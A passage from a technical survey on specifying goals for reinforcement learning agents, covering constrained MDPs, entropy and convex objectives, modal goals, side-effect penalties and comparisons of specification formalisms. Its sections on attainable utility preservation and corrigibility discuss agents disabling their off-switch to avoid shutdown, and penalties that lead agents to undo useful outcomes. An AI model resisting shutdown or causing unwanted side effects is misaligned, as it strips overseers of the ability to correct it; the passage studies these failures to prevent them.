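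Constraints can also make the best policy depend on where the agent starts, whereas an ordinary MDP has one policy that is best from every start. In Szepesvári's example, only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 on both. The second reward must average at least 0 across runs. If every run starts on the left, the agent must never move. If a quarter of runs start on the right, it can move in up to a third of the runs that start on the left, because the second reward earned on the right offsets the losses from moving.

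### Why the right multiplier can give the wrong policy

The usual way to learn under constraints is to fold them into the reward. Each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ, a nonnegative number that acts as a price, and the agent maximises

J₀ + Σ λᵢ · (Jᵢ − θᵢ).

For fixed multipliers, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single reward. Training raises λᵢ while the agent violates constraint i and lowers it while the agent does better than required.

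For the vacuum, λ is a bonus for each step at the dock. Never leaving is then worth 5 + 10λ, and leaving at once is worth 7 + λ, before subtracting 5.5λ from both. If λ is below 2/9, the vacuum should leave at once, which violates the constraint. If λ is above 2/9, it should never leave, which satisfies the constraint but gives up more reward than necessary. At exactly 2/9, both plans and every mixture of them are worth 6 after the subtraction. This is the best J₀ possible under the constraint, but the reward doesn't determine which mixture the vacuum should choose.

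This happens whenever all the solutions of a constrained problem are random. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so at the correct multipliers some deterministic policy must tie with the true solution. Szepesvári compares this to rock, paper, scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, every strategy is equally good for Alice, but if she plays anything other than equal thirds, Bob can adjust and beat her.

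*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with long-run averages instead of discounted sums. A robot monitors two regions that are connected only through a base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either region, and in a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal, and the robot then spends a third of its time in each region and a third at the base.

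With multipliers, a step at the base earns 1 and a step in region i earns λᵢ, apart from a constant. If both multipliers are below 1, the robot should spend half its time at the base, and it will neglect at least one region if the multipliers differ. If λ₁ is above 1 and above λ₂, it should stay in region 1 forever. If both are 1, every policy is optimal, including the one that solves the constrained problem.

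During training, the vacuum's multiplier keeps crossing 2/9, and the policy keeps switching between never leaving and leaving immediately. Szepesvári shows in a small simulation that the policy settles on the right probabilities if training changes the policy slowly and the multiplier quickly. With the speeds reversed, as in nearly all the papers he found that use two speeds, the policy keeps switching between the two extremes. He hadn't seen a full proof that updating the policy more slowly always works.

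### Multipliers as memory

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues turn the switching into the solution. Their method adds the multipliers to the state and has two stages:

1. In training, learn a policy that is optimal for each possible setting of the multipliers. This is ordinary reinforcement learning on a larger state.
2. In use, keep updating the multipliers from the rewards the agent actually receives, and act on their current values.

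While the robot is in region 1, λ₁ falls and λ₂ rises, until the policy sends it to region 2. Each multiplier effectively tracks how far the robot has fallen behind on one requirement. The robot meets the constraints over the whole run, even though none of the policies it switches between meets them on its own.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages then satisfy every constraint with probability 1, and that the average main reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2. Here η is the step size of the multiplier updates, and B is a bound on how far any reward can be from its threshold. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin. In a simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square, and it did so in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

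A stochastic stationary policy could also meet these constraints on average, so the memory isn't strictly necessary. It replaces randomness and lets the designer find a solution with standard algorithms. The drawback is that the agent must keep updating its multipliers for as long as it runs.

Newer algorithms also track the constraint in the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues (2022), which adds a running safety budget z to the state and gives a reward of minus infinity once z falls below 0, so that almost every run satisfies the constraint. The 2026 method also tracks z, but adds a bounded reward based on how the latest step changed z. Keeping the rewards bounded makes it possible to limit both the reward lost during learning and the total violation.

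*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* covers constraints on whole histories. The agent carries an artificial budget and chooses, along with each action, how much budget to leave for each possible next state. Finding the best division exactly is as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items under a weight limit. Rounding the budgets makes the problem manageable, and the resulting policy matches the best achievable reward while exceeding the constraint by only a small amount.

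### A constraint violates two axioms

Miura showed that several rewards with thresholds can express sets of policies that no single reward can. But Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra expressive power always requires giving up at least one of their axioms.

In their example, an agent takes two actions, each L or R, which gives four possible histories. It maximises its expected base reward, and its expected second reward must not be negative. Any lottery that meets this constraint is better than any that doesn't. The following payoffs make the argument work:

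| History | Base reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 4 | −1 |
| LR | 1 | −1 |
| RL | 2 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Let lottery K be an even chance of RL or RR. Its second reward averages 0, so it meets the constraint and is preferred to LL, which doesn't. Now suppose K and LL are each mixed evenly with RR. Both mixtures meet the constraint, but the mixture with K has an expected base reward of 0.5 and the mixture with LL has 2, so the mixture with LL is preferred. This reversal violates independence.

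For continuity, let lottery M be an even chance of LR or RR. It meets the constraint with an expected base reward of 0.5, so it ranks below K, which has 1, and above LL. Continuity requires some gamble between K and LL to be exactly as good as M. But K only just meets the constraint, so adding any chance of LL, however small, breaks it and makes the gamble worse than M. With no chance of LL, the gamble is simply K, which is better than M. (The paper uses RR instead of LL as the worst option here, which can't be right, because its argument about independence needs RR to meet the constraint.)

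Whether this counts against constraints or against the axioms depends on the constraint. If the threshold is a legal limit, the designer wants a sharp break there. If it is a rough guide, it is odd for a one-in-a-million chance of LL to outweigh any amount of base reward.

### Goals about which states are visited

Some goals don't start from rewards at all. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, ask what an agent should learn in an environment before anyone has given it a task. Their answer is to visit the states as evenly as possible. Let d(s) be the share of discounted time the agent spends in state s, which is its visit count multiplied by 1 − γ. The agent maximises the entropy

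H(d) = −Σ d(s) · log d(s), summing over s,

which is highest when all the shares are equal.

With two states, the highest possible entropy is log 2, or 0.69. A vacuum that never leaves its dock has an entropy of 0. One that leaves at once spends 10% of its time at the dock and 90% on the floor, for an entropy of 0.33. The coin-flipping vacuum spends 55% and 45%, for an entropy of 0.69, far above both policies it mixes. Maximizing entropy here means dividing time evenly, the same goal that failed the linearity test in the first section.

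Imitation and diversity goals also have this form. In imitation, the agent makes its shares as close as possible to an expert's. For diversity, it learns several policies and tries to make each policy's shares differ from the average across all of them. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) reports that researchers have used a goal of this general type to discover more creative play in chess.

Entropy is a concave function of the shares, so a search over the shares can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one. Hazan and colleagues show that entropy isn't concave in the action probabilities, because averaging the action probabilities of two policies doesn't average their visit counts. For example, a robot in a long corridor reaches both ends over repeated runs if it chooses once per run between "always left" and "always right", but it stays near the middle for a long time if it chooses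 again at every step.

Their algorithm therefore builds up a mixture of policies, from which the agent picks one at random at the start of each run:

1. Estimate the shares d(s) of the current mixture.
2. Give each state a reward equal to the rate at which the score would rise with a larger share of that state. For entropy, this is −log d(s), apart from a constant.
3. Find a good policy for this reward with an ordinary learning algorithm.
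4. Add the policy to the mixture with a small weight, and repeat.

A vacuum that spends 55% of its time at the dock earns a reward of 0.60 there and 0.80 on the floor. The best policy is to leave the dock at once, and adding this policy to the mixture with a weight of 10% lowers the dock's share of time to 50.5%. The reward is still slightly higher on the floor, so the next round lowers the share to 46%. The reward is then higher at the dock, and the vacuum learns to stay there. Smaller weights bring the mixture closer to an even split.

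Hazan and colleagues prove that for smooth scores, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best score grows only slightly faster than 1/ε and doesn't depend on the number of states. Entropy isn't smooth, because −log d(s) becomes infinite for a state the agent never visits. They fix this by adding a small constant inside the logarithm, but the bound then grows with the number of states. For 100 states and ε = 0.1, it comes to about 25 million rounds, each of which requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. The bound shows that the method works in principle, but it is of little use for predicting the method's actual speed.

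### A game with a changing reward

The multiplier method and the entropy algorithm both solve a series of ordinary problems with a reward that keeps changing. They are two versions of the same game. Suppose the vacuum should spend as close as possible to half its time on the floor. If x is the floor's share, the vacuum must minimise |x − 0.5|, and this distance has another form:

|x − 0.5| = max over λ between −1 and 1 of λ · (x − 0.5).

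An imagined opponent now chooses λ to make the result as large as possible, while the vacuum chooses a policy to make it as small as possible. For any fixed λ, the vacuum has an ordinary reward of −λ for each step on the floor. The opponent raises λ if the vacuum spends too much time there, so that floor time is penalized, and lowers λ if it spends too little, so that floor time earns a bonus.

The same trick works for every convex function, meaning one that curves upwards, because such a function equals the highest of its tangent lines or planes. Each tangent is linear in the visit counts, so it corresponds to a Markov reward and a constant. Maximising a concave function, such as entropy, works the same way with the signs reversed. In a constrained problem, the opponent sets the multipliers.

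In equilibrium, the opponent in the vacuum's game chooses λ = 0, which makes every policy equally good, so no single reward from the game would be enough to train the vacuum. Averaging the vacuum's policies over many rounds gives the solution, provided both players improve as the game goes on.

*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) uses this game when the expected totals of several measured quantities, such as speed, energy use and risk, must lie in a convex set. In each round the opponent chooses a weight for each quantity, and the agent solves an ordinary problem with the weighted sum as its reward. *Convex Markov Games* extends convex goals to several agents, each with its own function of visit shares, and looks for an equilibrium in which no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. It describes designing algorithms that scale to large problems as a challenge,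 even for a single agent.

### Goals judged on a few runs

The shares d(s) are averages over infinitely many runs. In any one run, the coin-flipping vacuum either stays docked throughout or leaves at once, so someone who uses it once would not see it divide its time evenly. The entropy of its time in a single run is 0 if it stays and 0.33 if it leaves, for an average of 0.16, while the entropy of its average shares is 0.69.

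Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) examine this gap in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*. Most research on such goals maximises F(E[d]), the score of the average shares, but a user who sees only a few runs cares about E[F(d)], the average score of the shares in those runs. The two are equal if F is linear, as it is for J, and generally differ if F is curved. Mutti and colleagues list imitation, exploration, diversity and CVaR as goals for which the number of runs matters. The number of runs doesn't matter for linear constraints on averages.

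They also prove a bound on how much an agent can lose by maximising the wrong objective. For an agent judged on n runs of T steps in an environment with S states, the loss is at most proportional to T·√(S/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. Multiplying the number of runs by 100 divides the bound by 10. The potential loss is therefore greatest when n is 1, as for a trading strategy used once or a robot trained in simulation and deployed for a single mission.

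In the task with two actions and two rewards, memory becomes useful again if the score is the lower of the two totals in a single run. The policy that tosses a fair coin at every step still has expected totals of 5 and 5, but in a typical run one total is higher than the other, and the lower one averages about 4.1. Alternating between A and B guarantees a score of 4.74. Because γ is above 0.5, some set of steps has discount weights that add up to 5, so a fixed schedule that takes A on those steps and B on the rest brings both totals to exactly 5. No stationary policy can match that, because it either repeats one action forever or leaves the totals to chance. Skalse and Abate's remark about non-stationary policies is therefore correct for this version of maximin.

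Enlarging the state again solves the problem. Mutti and colleagues show that for runs of fixed length, a one-run problem is equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose states record the history. Recording how often the agent has visited each state is enough, since the score depends only on these counts, but the number of possible records grows quickly. With 10 states and 100 steps, there are over four trillion.

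*The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that endless runs don't generally close the gap, and gives the first lower bounds on its size. In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) provide the first method for endless discounted problems judged on one run. They also convert the problem into an equivalent MDP and study how hard it is to solve. Their agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations from its current situation and concentrates on the most promising ones, so it doesn't have to compute a policy for every possible history. It outperformed the methods they compared it with, but it needs a model it can use to simulate the environment.

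## Goals about what the agent could do

Suppose a designer tells a robot, "You should always be able to return to the start." The robot must avoid places from which it couldn't return, but it doesn't have to go back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, a term philosophers use for facts about what is possible or necessary.

A modal task can be safer than its ordinary counterpart. A robot that learned in a simulator to avoid unsafe states may still pass right next to them, which is dangerous if the simulator understates the risk. If the robot instead learned to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one, it keeps some distance from the unsafe states.

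Skalse and Abate define these tasks with a modal reward R◇(s, a, P), which takes the environment's transition function P as an extra input. The same action in the same state can then earn different rewards in different environments.

### One door, two buildings

A robot starts in a hall with a door to a balcony. In either place it can stay or try the door. In the first building the door opens from both sides, but in the second it locks behind the robot. The designer wants the robot on the balcony as much as possible, but only if it could get back. The modal reward is therefore 0 for a step that ends in the hall. For a step that ends on the balcony, it is 1 if the hall is reachable from there and −1 if not. With γ = 0.9, two of the policies score as follows:

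| Policy | Door opens from both sides | Door locks behind the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Go out and stay out | 10 | −10 |

To reproduce both rankings, a reward would have to penalise the step through the door in the second building but not in the first. No ordinary reward can do this, because the robot never tries the door from outside, so each policy makes the same transitions and has the same J in both buildings. A reward on whole histories fails too, since the histories are also identical. The designer could penalise failed attempts to get back in, but a robot that never tries would avoid the penalty.

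Skalse and Abate's Theorem 3 shows that, for any modal reward and any single environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies the same way. It also shows that no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous", meaning that its dependence on P never affects the ranking.

The first half is easy to prove, because fixing P turns R◇(s, a, P) into an ordinary reward. The second half is true by definition, since Skalse and Abate call a modal reward vacuous if some ordinary reward matches it everywhere. The harder part is showing that a particular task isn't vacuous, which the example of the two buildings does for this one. Abel and colleagues describe similar tasks that no single reward can express across several environments, but in those tasks the designer wants the same behaviour in every environment.

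### Letting the agent supply the transition function

Skalse and Abate argue that writing an ordinary reward for each environment is not an adequate solution. To write such a reward for "always be able to return", the designer must list every state from which the start is reachable. They consider this "very much against the spirit of RL", because RL is supposed to work in unknown environments, and add that a method that requires a model of the environment is arguably not RL.

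This is a good objection to a designer working out the reward by hand, but the agent can learn the model, as R-Max and QR-Max do. The designer then writes one rule for all buildings, and the agent applies it using its own estimate of P. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy determines an approximate transition function. An algorithm can extract this function from the agent's choices between incompatible goals. The guarantee is trivial for agents limited to the simplest goals, and general agents don't perform equally well on all goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) points out this unevenness and therefore examines which individual transitions such a model gets right.

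For a modal goal, the model must be accurate about the transitions that matter, such as whether the door opens from outside. If the robot can't tell by looking at the lock, it may have to get stuck to find out. Getting stuck is a minor problem in a simulator that can reset the robot, but a much bigger one in a real building.

Skalse and Abate also sketch a method that doesn't need a full model. The designer names some tasks that the agent should be able to do, called affordances, and the agent learns the best achievable value V of each with Q-learning. The reward for the main task can then depend on these values. For "always be able to return", they suggest

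R◇ = R(s, a, s′) · tanh(V(s′)),

where R is the reward for the main task and V is the value of getting back to the start. If the robot can't get back from s′, V is 0 and it earns nothing. This works only if R is never negative. If the robot loses a point for every step, getting stuck would stop the losses, so a separate penalty would be safer.

To keep the robot away from danger, Skalse and Abate subtract the value of reaching an unsafe state, with a discount factor of about 0.7, so danger one step away counts about 25 times as much as danger ten steps away. They expect the method to converge when the agent stores its estimates in tables, but leave the proof and experiments to future work.

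### Logic for possible futures

Linear temporal logic can't express the robot's goal either. The nearest formula, G F hall, requires the robot to keep returning to the hall. Any LTL formula also has the same truth value in both buildings when the robot goes out and stays out, because its run is the same.

Branching-time logics describe a tree of possible futures instead of one run. The best known is computation tree logic (CTL), which combines LTL's temporal operators with E ("on some path") and A ("on all paths"). The formula EF hall means that some path leads to the hall. It holds on the balcony in the first building but not in the second. AG EF hall means that the hall remains reachable at every step, whatever happens.

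The paths must include every action available to the robot, not just the ones its policy would choose. Otherwise, a robot that chooses to stay outside would violate EF hall even if the door were unlocked.

CTL's E is also weak, because the path back may depend on luck or on someone else opening the door. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can require that the robot have a strategy for getting back that works whatever others do. *Learning Branching-Time Properties in CTL and ATL via Constraint Solving* (2024) covers both logics. Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) can require that the robot be able to get back with at least 99% probability.

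*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) prefers linear-time logic for reinforcement learning because each run produces a single trajectory. Branching-time goals can also be much harder to solve. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) states that finding a policy that satisfies a PCTL formula is undecidable in general if the policy may use the whole history. It gives a value-iteration algorithm for a restricted part of the logic instead.

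The robot's goal avoids most of this difficulty. Whether the hall is reachable from the balcony doesn't depend on the robot's policy, so the agent can work that out separately and then learn from an ordinary reward. Skalse and Abate suggest doing the same with PCTL formulas, using an existing method to learn whether the formulas hold.

### Relative reachability

Researchers have mostly computed what an agent could do in order to limit its side effects. A robot carrying a box across a room shouldn't break a vase on the way, but no designer can list everything it should leave alone. A simple solution is to penalise the robot when it can no longer return to the starting state. However, the penalty is the same for breaking one vase or a hundred, and it applies even when the task requires an irreversible change, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

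Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead measure how many states become harder to reach. Let reach(x, y) be the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps that the best policy needs to get from x to y. It is 0 if the agent can't get there at all. The penalty for being in state s compared with a baseline state b is

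d(s, b) = average over all states y of max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0).

The agent receives its task reward minus β·d. For the robot on the balcony, with the hall as the baseline and γ = 0.9, d is 0.05 if the door opens from both sides and 0.5 if it locks.

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines on small grids. In the first, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent should leave it alone. In the second, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would break it. In the third, it must push a box out of its way without getting the box stuck in a corner. These are the results for the penalty above, with discounting:

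| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Takes the sushi away | Correct | Correct |
| Doing nothing since the start | Correct | Rescues the vase, then puts it back | Correct |
| Doing nothing for the latest step only | Correct | Correct | Correct |

With the first baseline, the agent stops the customer from eating the sushi, because it is penalized when states that still contain the sushi become unreachable. With the second, the vase has already broken in the baseline state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by letting the vase break after collecting the reward. The third baseline counts each action's effects once. To catch delayed effects, the agent also simulates doing nothing for a while after each action.

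The third baseline still fails when doing nothing leads to disaster. On a winding road, an agent driving a car would crash if it did nothing, so it receives no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, or 100 million pairs for 10,000 states.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reaching states with earning rewards. They choose some auxiliary rewards R₁, …, R_k, often at random, and learn the action values Qᵢ for each. The agent then maximises

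R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing),

where "nothing" is the action of doing nothing for one step. Take two auxiliary rewards, one for each step that ends in the hall and one for each step that ends on the balcony. If λ = 1, going out costs 0.11 when the door opens from both sides and 0.58 when it locks.

Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it also penalises the agent for gaining abilities. This discourages an agent from disabling its off-switch, since avoiding shutdown makes almost every auxiliary reward easier to earn. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it doesn't discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

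Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grids. With a perfect model for looking nine steps ahead, it passed all five, including one with an off-switch and one with a vase on a belt. Relative reachability failed those two when its baseline was doing nothing since the start. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass with their baseline and the absolute value, so the random rewards probably didn't cause the difference.

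Their method failed the off-switch test without the lookahead. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch one step later, so disabling it immediately seems to change very little. The penalty before scaling is therefore at most 1, but it would be 250 at their γ of 0.996 if the comparison were with an actual shutdown.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent should complete its task without disturbing green patterns, which its reward ignores. They used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration. Compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, the results were:

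| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

A simpler penalty on every changed cell often prevented more side effects when nothing else was changing, but usually earned no reward in the last task. Attainable utility preservation was also sensitive to its settings. When its penalty was too large, the agent stopped moving.

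### Rewards for future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that someone may want the agent to do something else later. Each possible future task i is to reach a certain state, and it has probability F(i). If N_i(s) is the number of steps needed from s, the agent's extra reward is

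β · D · Σ F(i) · E[γ^N_i(s)], summing over i,

where D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that. This extra reward alone would make the agent take the sushi, since future tasks might involve it. The researchers therefore replace N_i(s) with the larger of N_i(s) and N_i(b), where b is the state the agent would be in if it had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. A future task that would have become impossible anyway then earns nothing. They prove that this removes any incentive to interfere in deterministic environments.

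The table gives the average number of interferences (for the sushi) or side effects per run. In the coin tasks, the agent can collect coins faster by pushing boxes into places where they get stuck.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
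| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The neural network could handle the largest task, but it was clearly less reliable.

In deterministic environments, this method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with a baseline of doing nothing since the start. With that combination, the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt, and the 2020 tests did not include that environment. The researchers prefer this baseline because of another example, in which an agent opens a door to go out and the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the baseline is doing nothing for the latest step only, the agent is penalized for opening the door but gains nothing by closing it. A baseline of doing nothing since the start gives it a reason to close the door, but also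 a reason to put the rescued vase back. Both actions undo something the agent did, and the formula does not distinguish effects that were the purpose of the task from other effects.

### Other people's options and AI agents

These methods also protect only what the agent itself can do. For example, a robot that carries a key loses none of its own options by locking a person out on the balcony. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this general point about the last two methods.

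In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) adapts attainable utility preservation to agents that can't observe the whole state. The penalty measures how much an action changes the expected value of each auxiliary reward under the agent's beliefs. If an action lowers the agent's estimated probability that its off-switch works from 100% to 60%, the change is 0.4. Nayebi ranks low impact fourth of five objectives, after deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable and telling the truth, but ahead of the task.

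Nayebi also proves that no single reward can keep an agent open to correction and shutdown across a certain class of environments. But the result assumes a badly flawed reward, which is positive for catastrophes and more than twice as large for tampering with the reward as for anything else. In the one-step version, Nayebi's own objective is a weighted sum of five terms, which is also a single number, so the improvement must come from what those terms measure.

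Recent work on language model agents that delete files or send messages addresses more directly whether an action can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) searches for actions that would reverse a proposed one and scores how much they would restore. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model or planner can't make an action easier to undo, but better tools or postponing irreversible steps can.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools into five classes of reversibility and puts 115 in the most severe. An exact reversal is possible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, restoring it is permitted, and no outsider has already seen or acted on the change. The same edit may therefore be reversible on a system that keeps backups and irreversible on one that doesn't.

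Their experiments also show why returning to the starting state is a poor goal when other people are working on the same system. Deleting a database table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it did before, but erased a row that someone else had added. Restoring a saved copy of a file also wiped out later edits. Merging the versions preserved edits made to separate paragraphs, but couldn't resolve overlapping edits automatically.

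## How the formalisms compare, and whether a larger state rescues the reward hypothesis

Reward machines, temporal logic and functions of visit counts can all express goals that a Markov reward can't, but a designer choosing between them also needs to know which goals each one can't express. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms for specifying goals. They say one formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The policies are stationary but may choose actions at random, and a ranking must compare every pair of policies, with ties allowed. The paper settles whether one formalism can express the other for all 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself.

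The formalisms fall into five groups:

| What determines a policy's rank | Formalisms |
|---|---|
| A standard objective | Discounted Markov reward; long-run average of a Markov reward; LTL; reward machine with discounting; regularised reward, which adds a term for the action probabilities in each state |
| The average score of single runs | Any function of the return; any function of several returns; any function of the trajectory |
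| A score for the averages or the whole distribution | Any function of J; any function of J₁, …, J_k; any function of the visit counts; any function of the distribution over trajectories |
| A direct ranking of the same things | Any ranking of the lists J₁, …, J_k; of the visit counts; of the distributions over trajectories |
| The policy itself | Any function of the policy; any ranking of policies |

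A function of the distribution over trajectories can express every goal in the first two groups. A ranking of policies can express any goal by definition, but only because the designer specifies the entire ranking.

### Formalisms that turn out to be equal

The three formalisms that score single runs are equally expressive. Even a function of one return can express as much as a function of the entire trajectory, because rewards can be chosen so that no two trajectories have the same return. Suppose there is one state, action A earns 1, action B earns 0, and γ = 0.1. The run A, B, B, A, … then has a return of 1.001…, whose digits show which actions were taken. A function of the return can therefore give each run any score.

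Functions of several expected returns, of visit counts and of distributions over trajectories are also equally expressive. If each transition has its own reward function, which gives 1 for that transition and 0 for all others, the expected returns are the visit counts. A stationary policy takes action a in state s with probability m(s,a)/m(s), where m denotes visit counts, so the counts determine the policy in every state it reaches and therefore the distribution over trajectories. With 100 states and 4 actions, this construction can require 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 reward functions. The same argument shows that the three formalisms in the fourth group are equally expressive.

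### What each formalism misses

Suppose an agent can stay in a room or leave it for good, and the designer ranks the policy that never leaves first, with all other policies tied below it. LTL can express this ranking with "always in the room", and so can a long-run average reward of 1 for each step there. Even a one-in-a-million chance of leaving at each step lowers both the probability of satisfying the formula and the average reward from 1 to 0. A reward machine with discounting can't express the ranking, because a policy's score approaches the score for never leaving as its chance of leaving shrinks. If all the policies that might leave have the same score, the policy that never leaves must have that score too.

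In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces a single run, which either satisfies an LTL formula or doesn't. An LTL formula therefore can't strictly rank three such policies, while rewards of 1, 0 and −1 can. Average reward ignores anything that happens only at the start. If two routes lead to the same final state, where the agent stays forever, they have the same long-run average, even if only one passes through a place the designer wanted the agent to visit.

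Applying a function to J, after averaging over runs, can express rankings that J alone cannot. In the day-and-night task, let the reward be 1 for B by day and A by night, and −1 for A by day and B by night. The two wanted policies have J = 10 and J = −10, while "always A" and "always B" have J = −0.53 and J = 0.53, so the absolute value of J ranks the two wanted policies equally and above the other two. But no function of a single J can express "use each of three actions at some point", because for any choice of rewards, some policy that uses only two of the actions has the same J as one that uses all three.

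A function of J can also express a threshold on a probability. Suppose the agent chooses once between A and B, and the designer wants it to choose A at least half the time and has no other preference. "Always A" and a fair coin toss should then tie, and both should beat "always B". No function of trajectories can express this, because its score for the coin toss is halfway between its scores for A and B. For the same reason, it can't rank both definite choices above every random one. A regularised reward can do so by penalising randomness, but it can't express the day-and-night task because its extra term is added up state by state.

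A formalism that gives each policy a real number cannot express lexicographic rankings. In the earlier problem, action A earns 1 on the first reward, C earns 1 on the second and B earns nothing. For each probability p of choosing A, with p below 1, it is better to choose C than B the rest of the time, so the policies with that p must occupy a range of scores. The ranges for different values of p can't overlap, since a policy with a higher p always ranks higher. Each range contains a fraction that no other range contains, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as values of p. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such scoring exists. A direct ranking of the pairs (J₁, J₂) does express the goal.

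### Limits of the comparison

The restriction to stationary policies affects some of these comparisons. The coin-flipping vacuum has the same visit counts as its memoryless counterpart, but a reward machine that gives 1 for leaving on the first step scores them 0.5 and 0.09. So when policies may have memory, even an arbitrary ranking of visit counts can't express everything that a reward machine can. Every proof that one formalism can't express another still holds, because the policies to be ranked still include the stationary ones. Many of the positive results, which show that one formalism can express another, remain open for policies with memory.

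Some of the equivalences also depend on functions that no computer could use, because reading a whole trajectory from the digits of a return takes infinite precision. Subramani and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with limited precision, continuous functions, or a cap on the number of rewards. They expect that functions of the trajectory would then be more expressive than functions of several returns, which would be more expressive than functions of a single return.

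The definition also lets the designer write a new specification for each environment. It therefore does not count it as an advantage of LTL that "eventually reach g" means the same thing in every environment, while a discounted reward needs a γ that suits the environment. Goals about what the agent could do also raise no difficulty under this definition, because some ordinary reward expresses them in any one environment.

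Subramani and colleagues don't assess how hard each formalism is to optimise, though they suspect the most expressive ones are intractable in general. Their results can therefore rule out a formalism for a given task but can't show which of the remaining ones is best.

### When a larger state is enough

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that a history-dependent reward becomes Markov once the state includes the history. For runs that end, this works for every goal that can be expressed as an average of scores given to each run. The reward for each step is the resulting change in the score. Such goals include delivering coffee, finding the best molecule and maximising the square root of the return.

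It also covers the day-and-night task. According to Bowling and colleagues, *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates that a simple procedure for constructing the state resolves that counterexample. Little memory is needed, since the three-state reward machine described earlier records only the last action.

Unending runs are harder to handle. "Always stay in the room" still works if the agent loses 1 when it leaves and the rewards are not discounted. But no reward on histories can add up to 1 for every run that visits state a infinitely often and to 0 for every other run. Suppose one did, and an agent could choose at each step whether to visit a. The agent stays away until its running total falls below 1/4, which must happen because a run that never returns to a has a total of 0. It then stays at a until the total rises above 3/4,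 which must also happen because a run that stays at a forever has a total of 1. If the agent repeats this cycle forever, it visits a infinitely often, so its total should be 1, but the running total never converges. As described earlier, a long-run average reward with memory can still make the right policies optimal for such a goal, but it doesn't preserve the full ranking.

### When no state is large enough

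Enlarging the state can't make the threshold on choosing A expressible as a reward. Each run consists of a single choice, so the state already contains the whole history. The goal concerns how often the agent makes each choice across runs, which can't be determined from any single run.

Bowling and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they attribute the problem with the variance penalty to their fifth axiom and say that a larger state can fix it. A larger state can make the best policy optimal, by giving the agent a stock and the right target, but it cannot reproduce the whole ranking. With κ = 3, a sure 0 scores 0, a sure 1 scores 1, and an even chance of either scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. Under any reward, on any state, the even chance would have to score between the other two. The ranking violates independence as well as the fifth axiom, and a larger state repairs only the second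 violation.

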